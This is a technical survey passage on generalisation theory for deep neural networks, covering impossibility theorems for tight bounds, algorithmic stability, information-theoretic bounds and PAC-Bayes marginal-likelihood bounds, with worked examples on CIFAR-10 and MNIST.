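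Zhang and Louis trained a 50-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST and changed only the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, from stochastic gradient descent with momentum to Adam. The path norm fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1, though the test error hardly changed. A measure this sensitive to the optimiser will often be far from the true error. For norm bounds, at least, this is a more direct explanation than a theorem about arbitrary labellings.

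### Which published bounds fall under the theorem

Gastpar and colleagues consider Theorem 2 to cover VC and Rademacher bounds, bounds based on norms or margins, sharpness measures, some compression bounds, and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. All of these depend only on the function class, the learned function and the training set.

Their example for margin bounds is a linear classifier on points spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1. The algorithm is biased towards the correct boundary and always returns it, so its true error is zero. But with 500 training points in 1,000 dimensions, the closest point is typically about 0.00008 from the boundary. A bound proportional to $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, with this distance as the margin $\gamma$, would be about 560 before constants. The bound is valid, but it is far too large to show that the classifier makes no errors.

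Gastpar and colleagues call their reading of the literature "expansive" and accept that others may disagree. They mention the objection that their definition of an overparameterised setting might not fit the cases of interest. The definition requires that no algorithm can learn the whole collection of distributions, which is true if the collection contains every labelling of a large set of images. But if it contains only realistic image-recognition tasks, ordinary training may learn them all, and then the theorem doesn't apply to that collection, however many weights the network has.

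Another objection is that a bound may not need to be uniformly tight. In practice, we can compute the bound for a trained network and compare it with the test error. Zhang and Louis did this with a PAC-Bayes bound that uses a fixed prior over functions, and got values close to the measured errors on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theorem of Gastpar and colleagues covers this type of bound, so a bound can fall under the theorem and still be tight on the datasets people care about.

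Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models specify the distributions for which it is tight, or make explicit assumptions about the algorithm. This seems good advice even if it is unreasonable to require uniform tightness. The compression bounds for image networks, for example, don't specify when trained networks will have short descriptions.

### From two datasets to one training set

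These theorems extend the argument from the random-label test, which a measure can pass if it depends on the training labels or the learned function. Bartlett and Long's theorem shows that the learned function alone can be too little information for a bound, and the theorems of Gastpar and colleagues show that adding the training set isn't always enough.

| Argument | What the formula may use | Case with low error | Case with high error |
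|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label test | Architecture, algorithm, unlabelled inputs | True labels | Random labels |
| Bartlett and Long | Learned function, sample size, confidence level; algorithm fixed | New inputs don't repeat training inputs | New inputs often repeat training inputs |
| Gastpar and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Function class, learned function, whole training set | Algorithm prefers the correct labelling | Algorithm picks any labelling that fits |

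As the arguments cover more kinds of formula, they become less informative about networks in use. The random-label test showed that class-level estimates fail for real networks on CIFAR-10, whether the labels are true or random. Theorem 2 covers far more formulas but doesn't imply that any of them is inaccurate on CIFAR-10.

Bartlett and Long state that their theorem applies however one obtains the bound, and nothing in the proof depends on the method, although Gastpar and colleagues describe it as a result about uniform convergence only. The more important difference is that Bartlett and Long's theorem concerns bounds whose formula can take the algorithm into account but not the training set, while Gastpar and colleagues' results concern bounds that can take the training set into account but not the algorithm.

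In the image example, the bound lacks information about the algorithm. If we know that an algorithm returns the same function whatever the data, then by Hoeffding's inequality its training error is an accurate estimate of its true error. Knowing the algorithm doesn't always help this much. Gastpar and colleagues prove that some algorithms that learn well have no bound that is tight for every distribution. But *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that stable algorithms, whose loss changes little when we remove training examples, can have tight bounds.

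## Bounds that depend on the training algorithm

A stability bound uses only how the learned function's loss changes when the training set changes, so it needs no description of the functions that training might return. Several measures of this change exist, and for the same algorithm one can take its worst possible value while another is close to zero.

### Uniform, average and loss stability

If we replace the $i$-th example $z_i$ of a sample $S$ with a fresh one, $z_i'$, we get a new sample $S^{(i)}$. Uniform stability is, as before, the largest change $\beta$ this can cause in the loss $\ell$ on any example, for any sample. Average stability is the expected rise in the loss on $z_i$ when we train on $S^{(i)}$ instead of $S$. Loss stability measures only how much the true error $L_D(A(S))$ changes when we remove some of the training examples.

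Average stability is equal to the expected generalisation gap. Since $z_i'$ played no part in training $A(S)$, its loss has the true error as its expected value, so

$$\mathbb E[L_D(A(S))-L_S(A(S))]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(A(S),z_i')-\ell(A(S),z_i)\big].$$

In the same way, $z_i$ played no part in training $A(S^{(i)})$. We can therefore swap the names of the two examples in the first term:

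$$\mathbb E[L_D(A(S))-L_S(A(S))]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z_i)-\ell(A(S),z_i)\big].$$

Each term on the right is at most $\beta$, so the expected gap is also at most $\beta$. An algorithm that depends little on any one example can't do much better on the examples it trained on than on new ones.

Average and uniform stability can differ greatly, as they do for the linear classifier with a million noise dimensions. Replacing a training example lowers the signed output on that example from about 36 to about 4. The prediction is still correct, so average stability is about 0.00004. But on the same example with its noise reversed, the replacement raises the signed output from −28 to 4. The prediction changes from wrong to right, so $\beta=1$. Average stability therefore gives the correct gap, while uniform stability fails just as two-sided uniform convergence did.

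Loss stability doesn't imply a small gap. A network trained on random labels has a true error of 90% however many examples we remove, so it is perfectly loss-stable, yet its gap is 0.90.

These results concern the average over samples, and the gap on one sample could be larger. Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 bound limits it, with high probability, to the order of $\beta\sqrt n+1/\sqrt n$. This guarantees nothing when $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, a typical value in convex problems. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) reduced the first term to $\beta\ln n\,\ln(n/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proved that a general bound can't be better than the order of $\beta+1/\sqrt n$, so only the logarithms in such a bound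 are left to improve. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$ they multiply $\beta$ by 167, so $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ still gives 0.75 before constants. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) improves the $1/\sqrt n$ term by making it depend on the variance of the loss, which is small when the true error is small.

### Convex problems

Suppose the loss is a convex function of the weights, its gradient is never longer than $L$, and the gradient changes by at most $b$ times the distance between two weight vectors. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent on training sets that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights and take the examples in the same order. If the step size $\alpha_t$ is at most $2/b$, a step on a shared example can't move the two weight vectors further apart. A step on the example that differs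 adds at most $2\alpha_tL$ to the distance, and this happens with probability $1/n$. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $(2L/n)\sum_t\alpha_t$, and the losses differ by at most $L$ times as much:

$$\beta\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t.$$

With $L=1$, ten passes over 50,000 examples at a step size of 0.001 give an expected gap of at most 0.02, regardless of how many weights the model has.

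Feldman and Vondrák point out that the best possible bound from uniform convergence is worse than this by a factor of order $\sqrt d$ in several standard convex problems with $d$ weights. A 2016 construction by Feldman shows why. It uses $2^{d/6}$ vectors of length 1, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1/2. Each training example is a random subset that includes each vector with probability 1/2. The loss of a weight vector on a subset is either 1/2 or its largest inner product with a member of the subset, whichever is larger.

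The zero vector always has a loss of 1/2, the lowest possible. Each of the listed vectors has a loss of 1 on subsets that contain it and 1/2 on the others, so its true loss is 3/4. But if $n$ is slightly below $d/6$, at least one listed vector is almost certainly missing from all $n$ training subsets. That vector minimises the training loss, at 1/2, but its true loss is 1/4 higher. Uniform convergence therefore fails even over the minimisers alone, unless the number of examples grows with $d$.

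Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ solves the problem. The minimiser then has uniform stability of about $4/(\lambda n)$ in any number of dimensions. For 10,000 examples and $\lambda=0.01$, the stability is about 0.04, and the penalty adds at most 0.005 to the objective for weight vectors of length at most 1. In Feldman's example, the penalised minimiser is the zero vector.

### Many passes over the data in non-convex training

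A network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so a step on a shared example can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to $1+\alpha_tb$. If $\alpha_tb$ is always 0.01, a single pass over 50,000 examples allows growth by a factor of about $10^{216}$. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the steps to $\alpha_t=c/t$. The runs are identical until they reach the example that differs, which usually happens late in the first pass, when the steps are already small. The resulting bound on $\beta$ is of order

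$$\frac{T^{\,bc/(bc+1)}}{n}.$$

If $bc=9$, the bound reaches 1 after about three passes over 50,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. A smaller $c$ allows more passes, but the later ones hardly move the weights, because the step sizes in the tenth pass add up to about 1% of those in the first.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that fast training is enough to prevent overfitting. But random labels take only a few times longer to fit than true labels. If they take three times as long, a bound proportional to the number of steps must be at least 0.90 for random labels and therefore at least 0.30 for true labels, about twice the Inception network's gap. In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) interpret the random-label experiments as evidence that people train networks for longer than this kind of stability allows.

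*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) acknowledges that stability analysis has had limited success with deep networks. It analyses networks that fit the training set with the smallest possible weights, without modelling the training steps.

### Parities and the limits of knowing the algorithm

Gastpar and colleagues (2024, Theorem 3) show that even an estimator that can use the training set and a complete description of the algorithm can't always estimate the true error accurately. They illustrate this with parity functions. A parity selects some of the bits in its input and returns 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 otherwise. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so if the correct function is a parity, any parity that training returns has a true error of either 0 or 1/2.

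Suppose an algorithm is trained on 50 random inputs of 100 bits each, and returns a parity that uses only the first 50 bits whenever one fits the labels. Finding such a parity means solving 50 linear equations in 50 unknowns. With probability of about 29%, the equations have exactly one solution whatever the labels are. That solution fits all 50 examples, but its true error is 0 if the labels come from a parity of the first 50 bits and 1/2 if they come from a parity that also uses later bits.

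For a randomly chosen parity of either kind, the 50 labels are then independent coin tosses. The sample and the returned function therefore have the same distribution in both cases, and no estimate is less than 1/4 from both 0 and 1/2. If the two cases are equally likely, every estimator is wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 14%. For similar functions with 11 possible values, the algorithm learns its preferred functions about 91% of the time, but every estimator is wrong by about 0.45 with probability at least 40%. By comparison, choosing between the two possible errors by coin toss would fail about 50% of the time.

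The general theorem divides the possible distributions into those the algorithm learns, with an error below $\varepsilon$, and the rest. Suppose no algorithm can reliably achieve an error below $\alpha$ across the whole collection, and samples from the two parts often look alike. Then no estimator can reliably get within $(\alpha-\varepsilon)/2$ of the true error.

The argument depends heavily on how alike the samples look. Testing a wrong parity on ten held-out examples would reveal the error with a probability of over 99.9%. With photographs, true labels probably couldn't be mistaken for random ones, because similar images tend to have the same true label. In response to the objection that parities are artificial, Gastpar and colleagues reply that networks can represent them, and that some specially designed networks provably learn a suitable subset of them by stochastic gradient descent.

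### Biases that rule out tight bounds

In the 2025 sequel, Gastpar and colleagues describe the algorithm's bias by a set $F$ of preferred functions. Whenever a function in $F$ fits the training data, the algorithm returns one that does. Suppose that $F$ has about $2^n$ members and any two disagree on about half of the inputs. Then there is a collection of distributions, all with labels from $F$, for which every estimator is wrong by about 1/4 or more with probability at least 0.16.

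A wrong function in $F$ matches all $n$ labels with probability about $2^{-n}$. On average, about one wrong function fits along with the correct one, and the sample contains no evidence about which is correct. An algorithm that picks one of the functions that fit is also unstable, because replacing one example can rule out the function it returned, and its next choice disagrees with that function on half of all inputs.

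This happens only when $F$ is about the right size. If $F$ were a thousand times smaller, a wrong function would rarely fit, and zero would be a good estimate of the error. If it were a thousand times larger, the algorithm would nearly always choose a wrong function, and 1/2 would be a good estimate. The true error is hard to estimate only near the sample size at which learning becomes possible.

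Another of their theorems shows that a harmful bias exists in every class with a large enough VC dimension $d$, provided that $n\le\sqrt d/10$. For 50,000 examples, $d$ must be at least 250 billion, about 150,000 times the number of weights in the small Inception network, so the theorem probably doesn't cover the CIFAR-10 experiments. Gastpar and colleagues list the case of sample sizes between $\sqrt d$ and $d$ as an open problem.

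They also prove that an algorithm does have a tight bound if it is loss-stable, meaning that removing several examples hardly changes its true error. For example, suppose we train on 45,000 of 50,000 examples and test on the other 5,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test error is within 2.3 percentage points of the true error with 99% confidence. If the algorithm is loss-stable, training on all 50,000 gives nearly the same true error, so the test error is a good estimate of that too. Image networks may well be loss-stable even though they memorise individual labels. But a bound obtained this way is essentially a held-out test, so it certifies the error without explaining why the network generalises.

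Gastpar and colleagues also relate tight bounds to the conditional variance of the true error, which measures how uncertain that error is after we see the sample. In the parity example, the error is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the variance is 1/16 and the standard deviation is the unavoidable 1/4. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) describes the relation as an equivalence, in which tight bounds exist exactly when this variance is small. This nearly restates what a good estimate is, because the variance is the smallest expected squared error any estimate can have. Calculating the variance also requires a probability distribution over possible tasks, which nobody has for photographs.

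### Gradients shared between examples

Chatterjee and Zielinski look for the cause of stability in the training data. Gradient descent averages the gradients $g_z$ of individual examples. Where many of these gradients agree, removing one example makes little difference to the average. They define coherence as

$$\alpha=\frac{\|\mathbb E[g_z]\|^2}{\mathbb E\big[\|g_z\|^2\big]}.$$

The quantity $\alpha$ is 1 if all the gradients are identical, and $1/m$ if the $m$ gradients are perpendicular and of equal length. So $m\alpha$ is roughly the number of examples, including itself, that each example helps.

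In their simplest illustration, a linear model has six weights and four training examples. Each example has its own feature, and in the "real" dataset all four also share the sixth feature. Each example then helps 2.5 examples, counting itself. The weight on the shared feature grows four times as fast as the others and ends at 0.8, so the prediction for a fifth example is −0.8 when the correct value is −1. In the "random" dataset, which has no shared feature, each example helps only itself and the same prediction is 0.

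They then trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, once with the real photographs and once with Gaussian noise in their place, and measured coherence on 50,000 examples. With photographs, each example helped about 20 others while the loss was falling, and about 40 at the peak. With noise, each example usually helped fewer than five. AlexNet was an exception, because each noise image also helped about 40 others at the peak, although photographs reached more than twice that. Only its first layer had the expected coherence of about 1 for noise. Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute the exception to averaging over the whole network, but they examined the layers separately only after the overall measure gave an unexpected result.

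One can compute coherence from training gradients alone, so it doesn't restate the gap, but it doesn't predict the gap's size either. It appears in their theorem only through the factor $\sqrt{2(1-\alpha)}$. A peak of 40 out of 50,000 means $\alpha=0.0008$, so this factor differs between photographs and noise by less than 0.1%. They call the bound "extremely loose" and use it only qualitatively.

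Their better evidence comes from replacing the average gradient of three small batches with the median, which removes directions that only a few examples support. When half of the ImageNet pictures were noise, ordinary training fitted both the photographs and the noise, and the generalisation gap was 77 percentage points. With the median, the network learned the photographs but not the noise, and the gap was 26 points. On photographs alone, however, the median reduced the gap only from 47 to 43 points, so the directions it removes account for little of that gap.

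### Two proposals from 2026

In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Katende (2026) follows two training runs that differ in one example and computes a certificate, an upper limit on how far apart they can end up. Each training step multiplies the certificate by the factor by which training scales existing differences, then adds the new difference that the step introduces. The experiments use linear regression with 256 examples and 512 features.

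| Training | Certificate | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, true labels | 0.0224 | 0.0604 | −0.004 |
| Gradient descent, permuted labels | 0.0185 | 0.0604 | −0.004 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, true labels | 0.0001 | 0.0604 | −0.004 |
| Adam, true labels | 28.3 | 0.2203 | 0.220 |

Neither the certificate nor the generalisation gap distinguishes true from permuted labels. Katende takes this as a case where stability isn't the relevant mechanism. A simpler explanation is that the labels contain almost no signal for the permutation to destroy, since their noise alone has a variance of 0.0625. Only Adam came close to fitting the training set, so the comparison is weak evidence about memorisation. The certificate correctly ranks Adam as the worst case, but its values for two methods with the same test error differ by a factor of 240.

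Katende also argues that the certificate must be large in some cases of benign overfitting, where replacing one example changes the predictions on rare inputs but hardly affects the average error.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe training by its effect on the network's outputs. Training reduces the loss in some directions, which they call the signal channel, and not in the others, which they call the reservoir. They prove that errors in the reservoir don't affect any test prediction. But their formulas imply that, with squared loss, a network that fits every label has no error in the reservoir and had none there at the start of training. So the theorem shows that noise is harmless if the network hasn't fitted it, but doesn't cover noise the network has memorised.

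Litman and Guo argue that noise in the signal channel accumulates like a random walk, while real signal accumulates steadily. This step assumes that the relevant gradients are already stable to order $1/n$. They also recover the expected gap exactly, as an average of each training example's influence on its own loss, but this restates the gap, as average stability does.

Their practical rule updates a weight only if the square of its average gradient exceeds the gradient's variance divided by one less than the batch size, so the gradients of different examples must agree on average, as in coherent training. They tested it by fine-tuning a small language model on preferences between pairs of answers, after swapping 30% of the preferences. Accuracy on clean preferences was 0.641 with the rule, compared with 0.566 with ordinary training. This supports the rule as a way to resist corrupted labels,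 but it doesn't test whether the theory predicts the generalisation gap for true and random labels.

### Information about the training set

Information-theoretic bounds use the dependence of the learned weights on the whole training set at once. If $I$ is the mutual information between the sample and the weights, in nats, the expected gap for losses between 0 and 1 is at most $\sqrt{I/(2n)}$. A network that fits random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes must contain at least 115,000 nats of information about those labels, so the bound is at least 1.07, which exceeds the largest possible gap of 1. The bound can be smaller with true labels. However, $I$ is often infinite for deterministic training with real-valued weights.

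A later version draws $n$ pairs of examples and tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair to train on. It then measures how much the result reveals about the tosses, which is at most $n\ln2$ nats. If the network fits its training set, any example in a pair that it gets wrong must have been held out from training. The losses on a pair therefore reveal, on average, exactly $\ln2$ times the true error. The error can be calculated exactly from this information, but only because it includes the losses on held-out examples.

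*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) cites work on the limits of such bounds, including a 2023 theorem by Livni on convex problems. Livni proved that for any algorithm that gets close to the lowest true loss, there are distributions on which the mutual information grows with the number of dimensions. The basic bound therefore gets worse as dimensions are added, even where stability gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

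## PAC-Bayes bounds and the probability of functions under a prior

The mutual information between the training set and the weights measures how far the result of training on one sample typically is from the average over all samples. Calculating that average requires knowing the data distribution. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the average with a prior over functions, as in the Occam bound. The bounds are small if the functions that fit the data are probable enough under the prior.

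### The PAC-Bayes theorem

The theorem concerns a predictor that draws a function at random for each input. Let $P$ be the prior and $Q$ the posterior, the distribution from which the predictor draws. $Q$ may depend on the training set in any way. Write $L_S(Q)$ and $L_D(Q)$ for the average training error and true error of functions drawn from $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ is from $P$:

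$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}\right].$$

It is zero if the two distributions are equal, and large if $Q$ often draws functions that are very improbable under $P$. For two coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$, it is

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a version of the theorem by Langford and Seeger, which builds on work by David McAllester. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over a sample of $n$ examples, every $Q$ satisfies

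$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S(Q)\,\|\,L_D(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

The left side is at least $2(L_D(Q)-L_S(Q))^2$, so the theorem also has a simpler but weaker form:

$$L_D(Q)\le L_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The KL divergence is the penalty for choosing $Q$ after seeing the data. The other term, $\ln(n/\delta)$, is only about 15 for 50,000 examples and 99% confidence. If $Q$ always returns the same function $f$, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P(f))$ and we get almost exactly the Occam bound.

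The proof starts with a function fixed in advance. Its training error is usually close to its true error, and the expected value of $e^{(n-1)\,\mathrm{kl}(L_S(f)\|L_D(f))}$ is at most $n$ (except for very small samples). The same limit holds on average over functions drawn from $P$, because $P$ doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, this average is then at most $n/\delta$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples. The next step uses an inequality that holds for all $Q$ at once and any quantity $\varphi$:

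$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}[\varphi(f)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_{f\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi(f)}\big].$$

Setting $\varphi(f)=(n-1)\,\mathrm{kl}(L_S(f)\|L_D(f))$ gives the theorem, since the divergence between the average errors is at most the average divergence. $Q$ appears only in this step, so we can choose it after seeing the labels.

### The cost of true and random labels

A natural prior for a neural network comes from drawing its weights at random, as one does before training. $P(f)$ is the probability that the random network computes $f$. The marginal likelihood $P(S)$ is the probability that the random network fits every training label, which is the sum of $P(f)$ over all functions $f$ that fit them.

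Now let $Q$ be the prior restricted to those functions. It gives each of them the probability $P(f)/P(S)$ and all others zero. The ratio $Q(f)/P(f)$ is $1/P(S)$ for every function that $Q$ can draw, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\ln\frac1{P(S)}.$$

$Q$ makes no training errors, and $\mathrm{kl}(0\|p)=-\ln(1-p)$. The theorem becomes

$$L_D(Q)\le1-\exp\left(-\frac{\ln(1/P(S))+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}\right).$$

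The Occam bound requires a single function with a high enough probability, whereas here many individually very improbable functions can add up to a large $P(S)$.

We can apply this to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Every function gives these images one of $10^{50{,}000}$ possible labellings, so the probabilities of all the labellings add up to 1. Their average is $10^{-50{,}000}$, which corresponds to a negative log probability of $n\ln10$, or about 115,129 nats. Some labellings may be far more probable, but fewer than one in a million can have a probability more than $e^{14}$ times the average, so a random labelling almost certainly has a negative log probability of at least 115,115 nats. At 99% confidence, the bound on the error is then at least 90.0%. This is vacuous, since random guessing also has an error of 90%. For a prior that spreads its probability evenly, the bound is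 also tight, because every function has a true error of 90% on random labels.

With the true labels, the bound is below 10% if $-\ln P(S)$ is at most about 5,250 nats, so $P(S)$ only has to be at least about $10^{-2{,}281}$. That is still more than $10^{47{,}000}$ times the average over all labellings. The architecture, the prior and the images are the same whichever labels are used. A class-level measure depends on which labellings the network can produce, while this bound depends on how probable the observed labelling is under the prior.

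### A Gaussian around the trained weights

A probability like $10^{-2{,}281}$ is too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting how many fit the data. Dziugaite and Roy avoided this problem by using Gaussian distributions over the weights, for which the KL divergence has a simple formula. Langford and Caruana had done something similar in 2001 for networks with two hidden units.

Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST digits to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Their prior was centred on the random initial weights, with the same variance for every weight. The posterior started centred on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each. They adjusted its centre and variances by gradient descent to minimise the bound. Larger variances usually lower the KL divergence, but eventually the added noise causes too many training errors.

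The table compares true and random labels for a network with 600 hidden units. The "noisy network" has weights drawn from the posterior and is the one the bound covers.

| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error, original network | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Training error, noisy network | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Test error, noisy network | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the noisy network's true error | 16.1% | 135% |

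The best known upper limit on the VC dimension was 26 million in both cases. For six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, the error bounds with true labels ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. Dziugaite and Roy believed these were the first non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more weights than examples. The bounds were at least about five times the test error.

The 135% figure comes from the square-root form of the theorem. The sharper form would give about 99%, which is still vacuous. The KL divergence for random labels is also much larger than necessary. A prior that gave all labellings equal probability would need only $55{,}000\ln2$, or about 38,000 nats, to fit them perfectly. The Gaussian posterior used five times as many nats and still got 11% of the labels wrong.

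### The marginal likelihood of a wide network

Part of this excess comes from working with weights instead of functions. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, prove that the KL divergence between two distributions over weights is at least as large as the divergence between the corresponding distributions over functions. For example, a narrow Gaussian covers only one of the $600!$ equivalent orderings of a layer of 600 hidden units. If the prior treats all orderings alike, counting the others could save up to $\ln 600!$, or about 3,200 nats, which is over 60% of 5,144.

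Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore estimated the marginal likelihood of the functions directly. In a very wide network with random weights, the outputs on any fixed set of inputs have approximately a joint Gaussian distribution, so the network behaves like a Gaussian process. They estimated the covariances of these outputs by running the training images through many random networks. With two classes, the label depends only on the sign of the output, so $P(S)$ is the probability that all $n$ Gaussian outputs have the right signs. This probability has no formula, so they approximated it with expectation propagation, a standard method that replaces each sign condition with a Gaussian factor.

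They tested the bound in over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures, including plain, convolutional and residual networks, all trained until they made no errors on the training set. The experiments used two-class versions of five image datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, and the handwritten-character sets MNIST, EMNIST and KMNIST. In tests with 10,000 images and a growing share of random labels, the bound rose with the true error and ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order.

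Valle-Pérez and Louis judge a theory of generalisation by seven requirements. The table gives their verdict on their own bound.

| The predicted error should ... | Result |
|---|---|
| follow the true error as the data become more complex | Met, for large enough training sets |
| follow it as the training set grows | Met |
| reflect differences between architectures | Met, but the method can't capture width |
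| reflect differences between training algorithms | Not met |
| be close to the true error, and at least non-vacuous | Met |
| be practical to compute | Partly met; about 100,000 examples is the limit |
| follow from a rigorous theorem | Partly met; rigorous only for exact sampling from the posterior |

This bound can never exceed 100% because of its exponential form, so a value below 100% is not enough to make it informative. With two classes, it has to be below 50%. The bound correctly predicted the effects of depth on MNIST and of pooling (combining neighbouring signals) on KMNIST, but the more advanced architectures differed little in test error, and the correlation disappeared for small training sets.

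The bound follows the learning curve for a reason that we can see by adding the training examples one at a time. $P(S)$ is the product of the probabilities that the posterior, after each set of examples, gives to the correct label of the next one. If $e_i$ is the probability of getting the next label wrong after $i$ examples, then

$$\ln\frac1{P(S)}=-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\ln(1-e_i)\approx\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}e_i$$

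when the $e_i$ are small. Divided by $n$, the cost is therefore roughly the average error over the whole learning curve. If the error falls in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this average is about $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the final error. For $\alpha=0.5$, the bound would be about twice the true error for every large $n$. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove this under conditions on how much the errors vary. Without the strictest condition the bound still falls at the right rate, but the constant may be different.

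The marginal likelihood is a little like a held-out test, since each label tests a prediction made from the earlier ones. But we can calculate it without training a network, from the labels and the distribution of random networks. It therefore relates good predictions to a property that the architecture has before training. We still need to explain why that property suits real data.

### The prior's preference for simple functions

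One proposed answer is that random networks tend to compute simple functions, and that real labels are simple too. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this for functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions. They measured a function's complexity $K$ by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

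The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so a function chosen at random is almost always complex. But in a ten-layer network with small random weights, the probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. These effects cancelled, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues then made the random weights eight times as large. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this didn't offset the huge number of complex ones. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the network with larger initial weights did much worse than the original on simple target functions. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

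The architecture can represent every function of seven bits, so the function class was the same for both networks. They generalised very differently, which no measure of the function class could predict. Larger initial weights might also affect how training proceeds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the prior completely. But Mingard, Rees and colleagues combined the prior with the probability that functions of each complexity fit the data, and could then predict the complexity of the functions that training found. This is good evidence that the prior matters, at least for functions of seven bits.

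### Training compared with sampling from the posterior

Ordinary training returns one function, while the PAC-Bayes theorem limits an average over the posterior. Valle-Pérez and Louis close part of this gap by showing that nearly all of the posterior consists of good functions. A function with a true error above $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The expected prior probability of all such functions that fit is therefore also at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds $(1-\varepsilon)^n/\delta$ on at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples. Dividing by $P(S)$ gives their share of the posterior. We set this share equal to $\gamma$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ then depends on the sample through $P(S)$, the full proof needs an extra $\ln n$. For all but a share $\gamma$ of the posterior,

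$$-\ln(1-L_D(f))<\frac{\ln(1/P(S))+\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(1/\gamma)}{n-1}.$$

Training doesn't have to match the posterior closely for the bound to be useful. Suppose the probability that training returns any given function is at most $M$ times that function's posterior probability. Training then returns a bad function with probability at most $M\gamma$, and we can compensate by adding $\ln M$ to the numerator. Even if $M$ is a billion, this adds only 21 nats, which raises the bound by about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 examples. However, nobody has proved such a limit for ordinary training.

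Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two distributions experimentally in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network about a million times, from different random weights, to separate odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They also used a Gaussian process to draw a million samples from an approximate posterior. To make functions countable, they treated two functions as the same if both gave the same labels to 100 test images. That leaves $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions that fit the training set.

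Only 913 of these functions appeared in both sets of samples, but they accounted for 97.70% of training runs and 99.96% of posterior samples. For each of the most frequent functions, the probabilities under the two methods were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for stochastic gradient descent and 1.61% for the posterior. Results for other networks, optimisers and datasets, including film reviews, were broadly similar.

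The agreement is less surprising than the figure of $10^{30}$ suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so about a hundred error rates largely determine the probabilities of all the functions. To agree, the two methods mainly have to misclassify the same images most often. The experiment also provides little evidence about improbable functions. About 2.3% of the training runs ended in functions that never appeared among the posterior samples, so their ratio $M$ is unknown.

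The remaining differences matter to practitioners. With another optimiser, Adagrad, and continued training after the network had fitted every label, the average error was 1.53%. The marginal-likelihood bound has the same value for both methods, so it can't explain such a difference. Mingard, Rees and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from that of how to improve a network that already does, and the bound applies only to the first. This division seems reasonable, since the choice of optimiser usually changes the error far less than replacing the true labels with random ones.

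### Approximations and tuned priors

The published values of the marginal-likelihood bound are estimates, because the networks have finite width, the covariances come from a limited number of random networks, and expectation propagation has an error that nobody has bounded. Valle-Pérez and Louis suspect that this error causes some of the differences between the predicted and measured learning rates. If the approximation overestimates $P(S)$, the reported number may not be a valid bound.

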